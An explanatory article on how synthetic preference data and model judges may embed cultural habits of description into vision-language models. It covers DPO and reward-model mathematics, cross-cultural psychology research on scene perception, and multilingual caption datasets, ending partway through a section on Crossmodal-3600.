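# Cultural viewpoint in synthetic preference data for vision-language models

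## How preference data for image models are made

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as captions for photographs, the contents of documents or answers to questions about pictures. Late in training, developers often tune these models on preference data, which are records that one output is better than another for the same input. In the early datasets, people compared the outputs. For many later ones, developers used another model to compare them, producing synthetic preference data. Any picture can be described accurately in many ways, and people from different cultures and languages differ in what they mention about a scene and which descriptions they rate as good. Preference data therefore reflect somebody's habits in what to notice and value, whether or not anyone chose those habits.

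### Learning to describe from captions

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open vision-language model with three parts. A visual encoder turns the picture into numerical features. A projection, which in LLaVA is a single matrix, converts those features into vectors like those a language model uses for words. The language model then uses these vectors and the user's question to write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

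Training had two stages. The first used 595,000 pairs of web images and captions. Each pair became a request for a brief description, with the original caption as the correct reply, and training adjusted the projection to make that caption more probable given the image. The second stage used 158,000 samples of questions and requests about images, with answers, all written by a text-only version of GPT-4. The researchers gave it captions of each photograph and a list of objects with their coordinates, and asked it to answer in the tone of an assistant who could see the picture. Any detail in an answer that was missing from both the captions and the object list would have been a guess.

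Machine-written descriptions now enter the process earlier. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba collected image-text pairs from the web, mostly in Chinese and English, and used its previous-generation model, Qwen2.5-VL, to rewrite the text into fuller captions covering object attributes, spatial layout and context. Qwen3-VL therefore learned to describe images in good part from its predecessor's captions.

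### Two true answers to one question

One photograph in the LLaVA paper shows people and luggage around a black sport utility vehicle in an underground car park. Its five captions are all true. One describes people trying to fit all their luggage into the car. Another starts with the vehicle, which someone is packing for a trip in a public garage. A third mentions luggage around a vehicle in a parking area but leaves out the people.

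Suppose a user asks what is going on in a picture, and a model produces two answers. Answer A describes a group of people struggling to load their bags. Answer B describes a black vehicle in an underground garage with suitcases around it. A preference record stores the picture, the question, both answers and which one was marked better, but not the reason for the choice. Training on this record pushes the model towards describing people and their aims if A was marked better, or objects and their setting if B was.

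An accurate description of an image omits most of the scene, so many different descriptions can pass an accuracy check. Choosing among them requires a judgment about what is worth mentioning, and the choice can reflect that judgment even when the chosen description is accurate.

Many pairs are less open to interpretation than this one. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 preference datasets, and the only category it states for nine of them is hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support. When only one of two answers mentions a dog that isn't in the image, viewpoint has little effect on which answer is preferred. It matters when both answers are accurate or both contain errors.

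### From verdicts to a changed model

Most methods that learn from such records assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it for text; with an image added it reads

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid I, x) = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_1) - r(I,x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers. The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The reward $r$ is a number that rates how good an answer is, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_1$ leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from the records.

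Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes no probabilities. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one question to the next. What a reward model learns depends on the comparisons it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained two small reward models on disjoint halves of the same set of edited captions. The two models reached similar accuracy on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

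The formula also uses the same $r$ for every rater. If 60 of 100 raters always want the people first and 40 always want the vehicle first, Bradley-Terry fits a lead of about 0.41 for answer A, the same as if all 100 raters each chose A 60% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) raises the general objection that human preference has several peaks, which a single averaged number hides.

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning: the model under training, called the policy, produces answers, and training raises its expected reward while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Write $\pi(y \mid I,x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, a frozen copy from before this stage. The objective is

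$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, questions and the policy's own answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a simple form:

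$$\pi^*(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\; \exp\!\big(r(I,x,y)/\beta\big).$$

$Z(I,x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal model's probability for an answer is proportional to the old model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from this result and removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for $r$, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for both answers to a question, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that contains nothing except the policy, the reference and the records. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for the reward that the policy implies for an answer, leaving out the part that cancels:

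$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid I,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\big).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference records. The winning answer is $y_w$, the losing answer is $y_l$, and $\theta$ is the adjustable weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. According to *DA-DPO* (2026), most multimodal alignment methods use this standard objective.

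Preference tuning can turn a slight preference among judges into a near-uniform habit in the model. At the optimum, the tuned model's odds of giving answer A rather than answer B equal the old odds times $\exp((r_A - r_B)/\beta)$. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$. With that value, if the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the verdicts favour A by 60 to 40, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, they would be 3 to 2. Real training runs do not land exactly on the optimum, so 58 to 1 is not a forecast.

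### Who gives the verdict

For the LLaVA-RLHF dataset, people picked the better of two model answers 10,000 times. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at $3,000. RLHF-V's annotators did the more laborious work of correcting the false passages in 1,400 answers. Human judgments reflect the raters' tastes, and they cost enough that developers looked for substitutes.

One substitute is a multimodal judge, a model that is given the image when it scores an answer. To make VLFeedback, a set of 80,000 entries, researchers collected answers from 12 models and had GPT-4V score them. A cheaper substitute is a text judge, a language model that scores answers about an image without being given it, usually using a written description (a reference caption) instead. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers about videos this way for less than $20.

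Some text judges receive even less information. *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) used a language reward model to rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and its formula computes the score from the answer alone. When the question was what passengers see from a train on a bridge, the winning answer ended by calling the journey "a visually engaging experience". The question did not require this praise, and no check against the picture could confirm it.

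Some methods combine these categories. In *VCap* (2026), the judge sees the image, with a reference caption as additional context, and scores correctness, completeness and text quality from 0 to 10. For Qwen3-VL, the judge was either Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can process images, or the language model Qwen3, and both scored answers against a reference answer. The stated aims for open-ended questions were helpfulness, factual accuracy and "stylistic appropriateness", the last of which leaves much to the judge's discretion.

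Researchers can also make preference pairs without collecting judgments of which response is better. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, had a model answer a question and then write a version with deliberate mistakes, and counted the original answer as the better one. Li and colleagues changed single words in web captions, so that a red fence became a blue one. Because both captions in a one-word edit mention the same things, a model learns almost nothing from the pair about what to mention. Such edits can also only test facts that the captioner thought worth writing down.

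Li and colleagues instead used human captions as winners and a model's captions of the same images as losers. The resulting reward model scored 0.36 on a benchmark, below chance, and tended to pick the caption with more hallucinations. They explain that a reward model learns every consistent difference between winners and losers, including author, length and style. These differences include habits of description, so training can create a preference for them that nobody intended.

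Public datasets rely much more on models than on people for their verdicts. In a March 2025 list by Yu and colleagues, people gave the verdicts for four of the 19 datasets, a model or automatic procedure did so for ten, and five entries name no source. The four human sets hold about 147,000 entries, while the ten automatic ones hold about 4.4 million, of which 3.25 million come from a single reasoning dataset. The list doesn't show how many datasets used a text-only judge, because it gives "GPT-4" both for VLFeedback, whose judge saw the images, and for datasets whose judge may not have seen them.

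*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also describes a move from early human datasets to AI feedback, motivated by cost, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the shift from human to AI-assisted feedback a clear trend. Human judgments are still used, however. *MSRL* (2026) describes human preference data as the typical training material for multimodal reward models, though scarce. Lin and colleagues add that the closed commercial models whose verdicts others copy themselves rely on a great deal of human annotation. A synthetic verdict is often derived indirectly from human ones, without a record of who the humans were.

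### Perceptual and evaluative defaults

Two kinds of default can shape these data. A perceptual default is what a describer or a model picks out and mentions when nobody has asked for anything in particular. An example is the captioner who wrote about luggage and a vehicle but left out the people. An evaluative default is what a rater or judge counts as good when the instructions leave it open. A judge who marks that caption down for leaving out the people is applying one.

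*CapRL* (2025) describes caption quality as subjective because one image can have several valid descriptions. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), reports opposite biases in two models used to judge captions: UnifiedReward favoured overly short captions, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured overly long ones. Swapping one judge for the other therefore changes what the trained model will write.

Each step in the making of the data gives one or both defaults a way in:

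| Step | Where a perceptual default enters | Where an evaluative default enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images and web text | Which scenes and languages have captions | Which pairs a quality filter keeps |
| Writing or rewriting captions | What the captioner or rewriting model mentions | What the instructions treat as a rich caption |
| Writing questions and answers | Which parts of the scene the questions concern | The tone and length of the finished answers |
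| Sampling candidate answers | What the model mentions unasked | How the developers choose which candidates to compare |
| Giving the verdict | What the reference caption includes, if the judge reads one | How the judge ranks answers that are all true |
| Combining verdicts | | Which disagreements count as noise |
| Training | The habits of the reference policy | The reward, which a small $\beta$ magnifies |

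If every candidate answer leaves out the same detail, no judge can reward an answer for mentioning it. Developers also tend to treat disagreement between judges as a defect. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), for instance, lists inconsistency across annotators among the weaknesses of human data. Some of that inconsistency is carelessness, but in a mixed group of raters some of it may be a real difference in taste. Using several model judges does not guarantee unbiased labels. *Learning What Matters* (2026), which introduces 321,000 preference pairs partly labelled in this way, warns that the labels may still reflect biases of current judge models.

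The formula for the optimum mostly separates the two defaults into different factors. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reflects what the model already tended to mention after training on captions, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ reflects what the judges rewarded. An answer that the reference policy almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high, so a perceptual default from the captions can persist even if the judge does not share it. With a text judge, the defaults are no longer separate, because whatever the reference caption left out also affects the reward.

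## What people from different cultures notice and mention in a scene

In 2001 the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett asked Japanese and American students to describe animated underwater scenes. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that people from different cultures mention different things about the same scene. According to *The "Michigan Fish" Task*, a University of Alberta page, participants watched eight scenes containing fish, other sea animals and plants. Each scene lasted 17 to 20 seconds and played twice, and participants then reported from memory what they had seen.

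The Americans' reports emphasized focal objects, the large, bright, fast-moving creatures that stood out in the scene. According to *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception* (Chua, Boland and Nisbett, 2005), the Japanese gave 60% more information than the Americans about the background, such as rocks, the color of the water and small things that did not move. *Culture and Point of View* (Nisbett and Masuda, 2007) reports that the Japanese were also more likely to see emotions in the fish. Participants chose which parts of the scene to report, so the experiment measured a perceptual default.

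Masuda and Nisbett also ran a memory test. Participants saw single animals against realistic backgrounds, and later had to say which animals in a new series they had seen before. The two groups did equally well when an animal appeared on its original background, but the Americans were more accurate when the background was new. One interpretation is that the Japanese had stored the animal together with its surroundings, so that changing the surroundings made the animal harder to recognize. If so, the groups differ in how they remember scenes as well as in how they describe them.

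### The theory of analytic and holistic thought

The fish experiment belongs to a larger theory, which Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) set out in *Culture and systems of thought*. They describe Westerners as analytic thinkers, who attend mainly to an object and its category and explain its behavior by rules, and East Asians as holistic thinkers, who attend to the whole field around an object and look for causes there.

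Nisbett and Masuda collect evidence for the theory from many tasks. In a 1972 study, Liang-Hwang Chiu showed children a chicken, a cow and some grass and asked which two went together. American children paired the chicken with the cow because both are animals, while Chinese children paired the cow with the grass because cows eat grass. In another study, adults watched cartoons of one fish moving in relation to a group. Chinese participants were more likely to attribute its movements to the other fish, and Americans to something within the fish itself. These tasks suggest that a holistic description, besides mentioning more scenery than an analytic one, might also describe more of the relationships between things in the scene.

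The theory makes a strong prediction about individuals as well as groups. If holistic thought is a general style, a person who attends more to backgrounds should also see overall shapes faster and be more inclined to group things by their relationships. Much of the later dispute is about this prediction. A person can have a stable habit of mentioning backgrounds without having a general cognitive style, so the theory could be wrong even if the result about descriptions is correct.

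### Where people look

People might describe a scene differently because they look at, remember or choose to report different parts of it. Chua and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by recording eye movements. They recruited 25 European American and 27 Chinese graduate students at the University of Michigan. The Chinese students had all grown up and taken their first degrees in China. The eye-movement analysis excluded participants with poor recordings or poor memory performance, leaving 21 Americans and 24 Chinese.

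Each participant saw 36 photographs, for three seconds each, of a single animal or object, such as a car or a boat, against a complex background. Their only task was to rate how much they liked each picture from 1 to 7. An eye tracker recorded fixations, the pauses during which people take in detail, and saccades, the jumps between them.

The Americans and the Chinese behaved alike for the first 300 to 400 milliseconds, then diverged. The Americans reached the focal object 118 milliseconds sooner on average, and between about 420 and 1,100 milliseconds they looked at it more than at the background. The Chinese did not look significantly more at the object than at the background at any point in the three seconds. The Chinese also made more fixations in total, and all of the extra ones were on the background.

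In a memory test afterwards, the Chinese participants were less likely to recognize an object on a new background, the same pattern as in 2001. Chua and colleagues concluded that the memory difference probably comes from how people view scenes, and not only from cultural norms about what to report.

They computed 18 correlations between eye-movement measures and the size of the memory effect, and only two were even marginally significant, which weakens that conclusion. The participants who looked most at backgrounds were not clearly the ones whose memory depended most on them. The groups differed in both eye movements and memory, but the study does not establish that one difference caused the other.

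### Attempts to repeat the result

Other laboratories had trouble finding the difference in gaze, and *Culture shapes how we look* (Duan, Wang and Hong, 2016) lists several failed attempts. Rayner and colleagues found in 2007 that culture had little effect on how people viewed scenes. In 2009, Evans, Rotello, Li and Rayner compared Chinese and American participants using the same materials as Chua and colleagues and found no difference. Another study that year, which used pictures of unusual scenes, also found none.

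The failed replication that used the original pictures is the hardest to dismiss. Chua and colleagues had 45 usable participants, and several of their main comparisons had p-values near 0.02, which is weak support for an effect in a sample that small. Chance could have made the replication miss a real difference, but it could also have made the original study exaggerate a small one.

Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka (2020), in *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, ran a larger comparison of Czech and Taiwanese students. They tested 129 people and kept 58 from each country for the eye-movement analysis. Participants viewed 60 photographs for four seconds each and rated how much they liked them. Half of the photographs had one focal object and half had two. The averages per picture were:

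| Measure | Czech, one object | Taiwanese, one object | Czech, two objects | Taiwanese, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on a focal object | 91.0% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Fixations on focal objects | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Fixations on background | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Time on focal objects (ms) | 1,949 | 2,023 | 1,982 | 2,035 |
| Time on background (ms) | 966 | 1,218 | 838 | 1,138 |
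| Moves between object and background | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Moves between the two objects | | | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Only some of the results fit the theory. As expected, the Czechs made more fixations on focal objects, and the Taiwanese spent more time on backgrounds. But nearly everyone looked at a focal object first, and the two groups spent about the same time on focal objects. The Czechs also shifted their gaze between the two objects more often, although under the theory holistic viewers should attend more to relationships.

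The gap in background time is large by statistical standards but modest as a share of viewing. With one focal object, the Taiwanese students spent 38% of their recorded fixation time on the background, and the Czechs spent 33%. Some of the difference in milliseconds may come from the equipment, because the two laboratories used different eye trackers and the one in Taiwan recorded more fixation time overall.

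The same students took a test in which small digits formed a large digit, and they had to name either the large digit or the small ones as fast as possible. Both groups were faster with the large digit, and the difference in speed was not significantly greater for the Taiwanese students. Contrary to the individual-level prediction, a student's score on this test also did not predict where that student looked in the photographs.

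*Exploring cross-cultural variations in visual attention patterns inside and outside national borders* (Šašinková, Čeněk and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer difference in virtual reality, tracking the eyes of 242 people as they viewed three-dimensional scenes. Taiwanese participants looked at focal objects for an average of 688 milliseconds, compared with 1,217 in Ghana, 1,327 in eastern Turkey, 1,547 in Czechia and 1,761 in western Turkey. The two Turkish samples were further apart than the Czech and Ghanaian ones, so a person's country is a poor guide to how they look at a scene.

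What is in the picture matters too, because people might look longer at an object they have never seen before, and an object familiar in Michigan may be unfamiliar in Beijing. Chua and colleagues asked participants which objects they had seen before the study, in life or in pictures, and adjusting for the answers did not change the results. This check did not cover whole settings, and the picture set was mostly, but not entirely, culturally neutral.

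Strong visual cues can hide most of a cultural difference. *Cross-cultural similarities and differences in perception of tasks of varying complexity* (Čeněk, 2025) describes a 2016 experiment in which European Canadians and Japanese looked for changes between two versions of a picture. When the focal object changed very noticeably, most of the cultural difference disappeared. Čeněk also reviews older research suggesting that people with little exposure to pictorial art interpret depth in drawings differently, so familiarity with pictures in general can matter outside student samples.

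### A test in eleven countries

In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. They registered their design in advance, which limits the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. The study appeared online in December 2024, and the University of the Philippines publicized it in July 2026 under the title *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026).

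Participants did not have to describe a scene in any of the three tasks. Two tasks used figures made of smaller figures, like the large digit made of small digits. Čeněk, a co-author, describes one as a search task and the other as matching figures by similarity. In the third, participants had to find a simple shape hidden in a more complex one. Success at seeing the large figure counted as holistic, and success at picking out a part as analytic.

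Lacko and colleagues analyzed reaction times with models that treat a decision as evidence accumulating until it reaches a threshold. This helps to separate how quickly people process a figure from how cautiously they answer. The distinction was useful because, in the earlier Czech-Taiwanese comparison, the Taiwanese took about twice as long as the Czechs to respond to both the large and the small digits.

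The countries differed, but not along the predicted East-West line. According to the University of the Philippines, the Filipino results closely resembled the Slovak ones. Scores for national individualism, which the theory links to analytic thought, were associated with both kinds of processing. Lacko and colleagues also looked for groups of people who were strong on one dimension and weak on the other, and found none.

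This is good evidence against a single analytic or holistic style that appears in every task. It is weaker evidence about the original contrast, because Taiwan was the only East Asian sample and no samples came from the United States, Canada or Japan. It provides almost no evidence about how people describe scenes, since someone can find a hidden triangle quickly and still begin a description of a harbor with the weather.

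Čeněk similarly concludes from the wider body of work that cultural differences exist but depend on the task and even on the measure, with gaze at objects and backgrounds among the more reliable measures. Čeněk treats "analytic" and "holistic" as names for a bundle of partly separate processes. Results from tests with letters and shapes therefore cannot replace samples of what people say about pictures. Deciding whether the East-West contrast is also a stereotype requires ethical argument as well as data.

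### Looking in order to describe

Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, ran the experiment that comes closest to the work of a human captioner. They took the underwater scenes from the 2001 study, made the fish brighter and faster, and recorded eye movements while students in Canada and Japan watched eight scenes of about 25 seconds each.

In the first study, 35 European Canadians and 34 Japanese only watched the videos. Both groups looked mostly at the fish, and their gaze patterns did not differ significantly. In the second study, the researchers told 31 other European Canadians and 35 other Japanese beforehand that they would have to describe each video in as much detail as possible for one minute. This time the Canadians looked longer at the fish and the Japanese looked longer at the background, though both groups still spent most of their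 time on the fish.

When asked to describe the scene, both groups paid more attention to the background than the passive viewers had. The increase was greater among the Japanese, who also looked less at the fish, while the Canadians looked at the fish for about as long as the Canadian passive viewers had. The evidence that the cultural difference depended on the instruction was moderate (p < 0.02) and comes from comparing separate studies with different participants.

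The descriptions differed as well. The two groups produced similar amounts of speech, but the Canadians said more about the fish and the Japanese more about the background. Senzaki and colleagues used the coding scheme from 2001, which splits speech into small units and assigns each to the foreground or the background. "Red fish was swimming around" has three foreground units: a color, an object and a behavior. A Japanese sentence meaning that a fish was swimming in blue water has two foreground units, for the fish and its swimming, and two background units, for the color and the water. Coders worked in each language without translating.

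People who looked more at the background also tended to talk more about it (correlation 0.61). To test whether the descriptions could account for the cultural difference in gaze, Senzaki and colleagues added them to their statistical model. The direct link between culture and gaze became much weaker and was no longer significant. They interpret this as a sign that preparing to tell a culturally familiar kind of story guides where people look. However, people gave their descriptions after the viewing, so they may also have described whatever they had looked at longest.

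On either reading, these results help explain the mixed replication record. If cultural habits guide attention most when people have something to tell, a study of silent viewing may find little difference. That can't be the full explanation, because Chua and colleagues found a difference when people only rated pictures, and Evans and colleagues found none with the same pictures. But captioning always involves telling somebody something, so an annotator who has to write a detailed description is in the same situation as the participants in the second study, where the difference appeared.

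### Grammar

Speakers of different languages might mention different things because of their grammars. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, proposed that the structure of Japanese could account for the result of the fish experiment. They compared Japanese speakers with Chinese speakers. The theory of holistic thought classes both groups as holistic thinkers, but Japanese puts the verb at the end of a sentence, while Chinese usually puts it between subject and object, as English does. A difference between the two groups would therefore be hard to explain by an East-West divide alone.

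Rhode, Voyer and Gleibs tested the idea in *Does Language Matter?* (2016) with speakers of English, Chinese and Korean. They expected Korean speakers to pay more attention to the setting than Chinese speakers, because Korean, like Japanese, puts the verb last. Their results supported a difference between the two Asian groups, though they acknowledged that other cultural factors might contribute to it.

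Senzaki and colleagues scored the first sentence of each description in a way that kept word order within it from producing a difference. "The fish was swimming in the ocean" and "In the ocean, the fish was swimming" earned the same points. Grammar could still affect the count of everything said in a minute. Japanese speakers often leave out a subject that is clear from context, so someone who talks at length about one fish may name it only once. But this would not explain why the two groups' eyes also moved differently.

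The most recent evidence suggests that grammar has a limited effect on gaze. Coco, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production*, recorded 24 English, 28 Portuguese and 20 Japanese speakers as they described 24 indoor scenes. For pairs of trials, they calculated how similar the sentences were in meaning and in grammatical structure, and how similar the speakers' gaze paths were.

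When two sentences had similar meanings, the speakers' eye movements were also similar, both within each of the three languages and across them. Grammatical similarity had a smaller effect, which appeared only between descriptions of the same scene in the same language, and only early in planning, before the person began to speak. What people look at seems closely connected to what they mean to say in all three languages.

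This does not show that speakers of the three languages choose to say the same things. Before each scene, participants saw a word, such as "man" or "knife", naming the object to describe. They therefore had little choice about what to mention, which is the choice that matters for a caption. Cultures may still differ in that choice, and the experiment makes it less likely that such a difference is merely a by-product of word order.

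Studies of bilinguals also point to influences other than language. Čeněk cites research from 2004 in which Chinese-English bilinguals grouped objects by their relationships more than European Americans did. The language of the test had only modest effects, which varied with the task.

### Upbringing and surroundings

Grammar may be only part of the answer, and people may also learn what to mention from those who talk to them as children. Nisbett and Masuda report a 1993 study by Fernald and Morikawa of mothers playing with toys with their children. American mothers tended to draw attention to objects and their properties, such as a truck's nice wheels. Japanese mothers talked more about feelings and relationships, for example by telling a child who threw the truck that the wall said "ouch".

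Such remarks briefly describe a shared scene, and a child who hears thousands of them could learn what people find worth mentioning. This could plausibly shape what the child notices by default, but a study of mothers' speech can't show that the children grew into adults who describe pictures in the same way. In several studies that Nisbett and Masuda review, Asian Americans gave answers between those of East Asians and European Americans, usually closer to those of European Americans, which fits the general idea that experience matters.

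The usual explanation extends beyond childhood to how society is organized. Chua and colleagues suggest that East Asians live in complex networks of prescribed roles, which make it useful to watch the context, while Westerners are freer to concentrate on objects and their own goals. Researchers have tried to test this with questionnaires on how independent or interdependent people consider themselves. Čeněk's team gave a 42-item version in seven countries of central and southern Europe, but the results became comparable only after the team dropped the Czech sample and cut the questionnaire to ten items. The social explanation remains hard to test without a better measure.

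The places people live in may also affect what they notice. Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda photographed streets in Japanese and American cities for *Culture and the Physical Environment* (2006). The Japanese scenes contained more objects and were more ambiguous. Both Japanese and American participants who had looked at the Japanese scenes then noticed more changes in the backgrounds of other pictures than those who had looked at the American scenes.

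*Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention* (Ueda and Komiya, 2012) found a similar effect in eye movements. Participants viewed culturally neutral pictures, such as a dog in a park, then either Japanese or American scenes, and then neutral pictures again. Those who had seen Japanese scenes moved their eyes over a wider area than before and looked less at the central object. American scenes produced no significant change.

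These two experiments suggest that at least part of the difference can change. If a short series of photographs can lead someone to look at more of a scene, the order in which annotators see images might also influence their captions, though neither study tested that. The experiments also show why nationality is a crude label for an annotator's viewpoint, since a person's recent surroundings may matter as well as the country where they grew up.

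### Illusions and basic vision

People from different cultures may also differ in how they see a picture, not only in what they look at and mention, and psychologists have long used visual illusions to study this. The Coffer illusion is a pattern of short lines that can be seen as either rectangles, like the panels of a door, or circles. Kroupin and colleagues (2025), in *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, showed it to people in the United States and Britain and to Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia. Of the American and British participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of the Himba villagers saw only circles or saw circles first.

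Kroupin and colleagues suggest that exposure to right angles, which are common in towns, may shape how people see. In the 1960s, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits used a similar "carpentered world" hypothesis to explain why some groups were less susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with arrowheads pointing outwards looks shorter than an equal line with arrowheads pointing inwards.

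Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone (2025) reject that explanation in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* They point out that several nonhuman animals are susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, that it works with curved shapes as well as straight lines, and that children born blind experience it soon after surgery gives them sight. These findings would be unexpected if people acquired the illusion by living among rectangular buildings. They also find the older cross-cultural data inconsistent.

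The two conclusions are compatible. In the Müller-Lyer illusion people misjudge a length, and evidence collected by Amir and Firestone suggests that the mistake comes from visual processes shared across cultures and even species. The Coffer pattern contains both shapes, and the groups differed in which one they noticed first. It is therefore more like an ordinary photograph, which also contains more than anyone reports. However, the contrast is between urban and rural life, so it does not support a division between East and West.

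### What people say is enough

Psychologists need to know whether a cultural difference arises in what people look at, what they remember or what they say. The distinction matters less for captions, because a caption dataset contains people's words but no record of how they arrived at them.

The evidence about what people say is also more consistent than the evidence about where they look. Descriptions of the underwater scenes differed in the predicted direction in 2001 and again in 2014. The Czech-Taiwanese comparison and the eleven-country study, which had mixed and contrary results, did not collect descriptions. But the evidence from descriptions comes only from students in Japan and North America talking about cartoon fish, so it would be rash to extend the numbers to Ghanaian or Brazilian annotators, or even to Chinese ones.

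The opening sentence of those descriptions is the part most like a short caption, and Senzaki and colleagues coded it separately for all eight videos. On average, the Canadians mentioned a focal object in 4.9 of the eight opening sentences and the Japanese in 3.1. The Canadians mentioned the background in 2.7 and the Japanese in 4.6. If a developer kept only those sentences as captions, focal objects would appear about 1.6 times as often in the Canadian captions as in the Japanese ones, and the background would appear about 1.7 times as often in the Japanese captions.

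## What multilingual caption datasets record

The experiments with underwater scenes involved a few dozen students at a time. Caption datasets hold hundreds of thousands of descriptions of ordinary photographs, and some describe the same photographs in several languages. They therefore allow a much larger test of whether speakers of different languages mention different things. But researchers built most of these datasets to train or test captioning models, and many of the captions are translations, so a Korean caption may record what an English speaker chose to mention.

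### Translated and native captions

Much of this material goes back to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five English captions each. In *Crossmodal-3600*, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) ran COCO's captions through Google's translation service to train multilingual captioning models. The result, COCO-35L, covers English and 34 other languages. They made CC3M-35L in the same way from Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with English text, which gave about 116 million captions in 35 languages. Apart from translation errors, the translated captions in both datasets contain only what was in the English text.

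A native caption is one that a speaker of the language writes while looking at the image. *Multi30K*, by Elliott, Frank and Sima'an (2016), contains both translated and native German captions for photographs that already had English descriptions. Professional translators translated 31,014 of the English descriptions, and crowdworkers independently wrote another 155,070 descriptions in German. In one of the paper's examples, the English and native German descriptions of a photograph are all accurate but include different details, such as the color of a shirt or the scaffolding. A faithful translation could not differ from the original in this way. The French and Czech captions added later are translations, according to *MULE* (2019), a paper on multilingual image search.

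Japanese has the largest native collection of captions for COCO's photographs. For *STAIR Captions*, Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi (2017) gathered 820,310 Japanese captions for 164,062 images. They found that a model trained on these captions wrote better and more natural Japanese than a pipeline that captioned in English and then translated. It is unclear from this result whether the improvement came from what the captions mentioned or only from more fluent wording. *MULE* also describes a smaller Japanese set, YJ Captions, and a Chinese one with 22,218 native descriptions. *Image captioning in different languages* (2024) cites DIDEC, a Dutch corpus that combines image descriptions with eye tracking.

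| Dataset | Languages other than English | Origin of those captions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-35L | 34 | Machine translation | Five captions per language for about 118,000 images |
| CC3M-35L | 34 | Machine translation | 3.3 million captions per language |
| Multi30K, translated part | German, French, Czech | Translation, by professionals for German | 31,014 captions in German |
| Multi30K, independent part | German | Native, by crowdworkers | 155,070 captions |
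| YJ Captions | Japanese | Native | Five captions each for about 26,000 images |
| STAIR Captions | Japanese | Native | 820,310 captions |
| Crossmodal-3600 | 35 | Mostly native, after rating English captions | 261,375 captions, including English |

### How annotators wrote the captions in Crossmodal-3600

Crossmodal-3600 covers far more languages than the other native sets, and researchers have used it to compare what speakers of different languages mention. Thapliyal and colleagues chose 30 languages roughly by their share of web content, then added English and five others: Bengali, Cusco Quechua, Maori, Swahili and Telugu. They selected 100 photographs for each language. For nearly all the languages, these came from an area where people speak the language, but the Hindi photographs could come from anywhere because the team had already used the suitable ones for Bengali and Telugu. They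 also suspect that tourists took some of the photographs.

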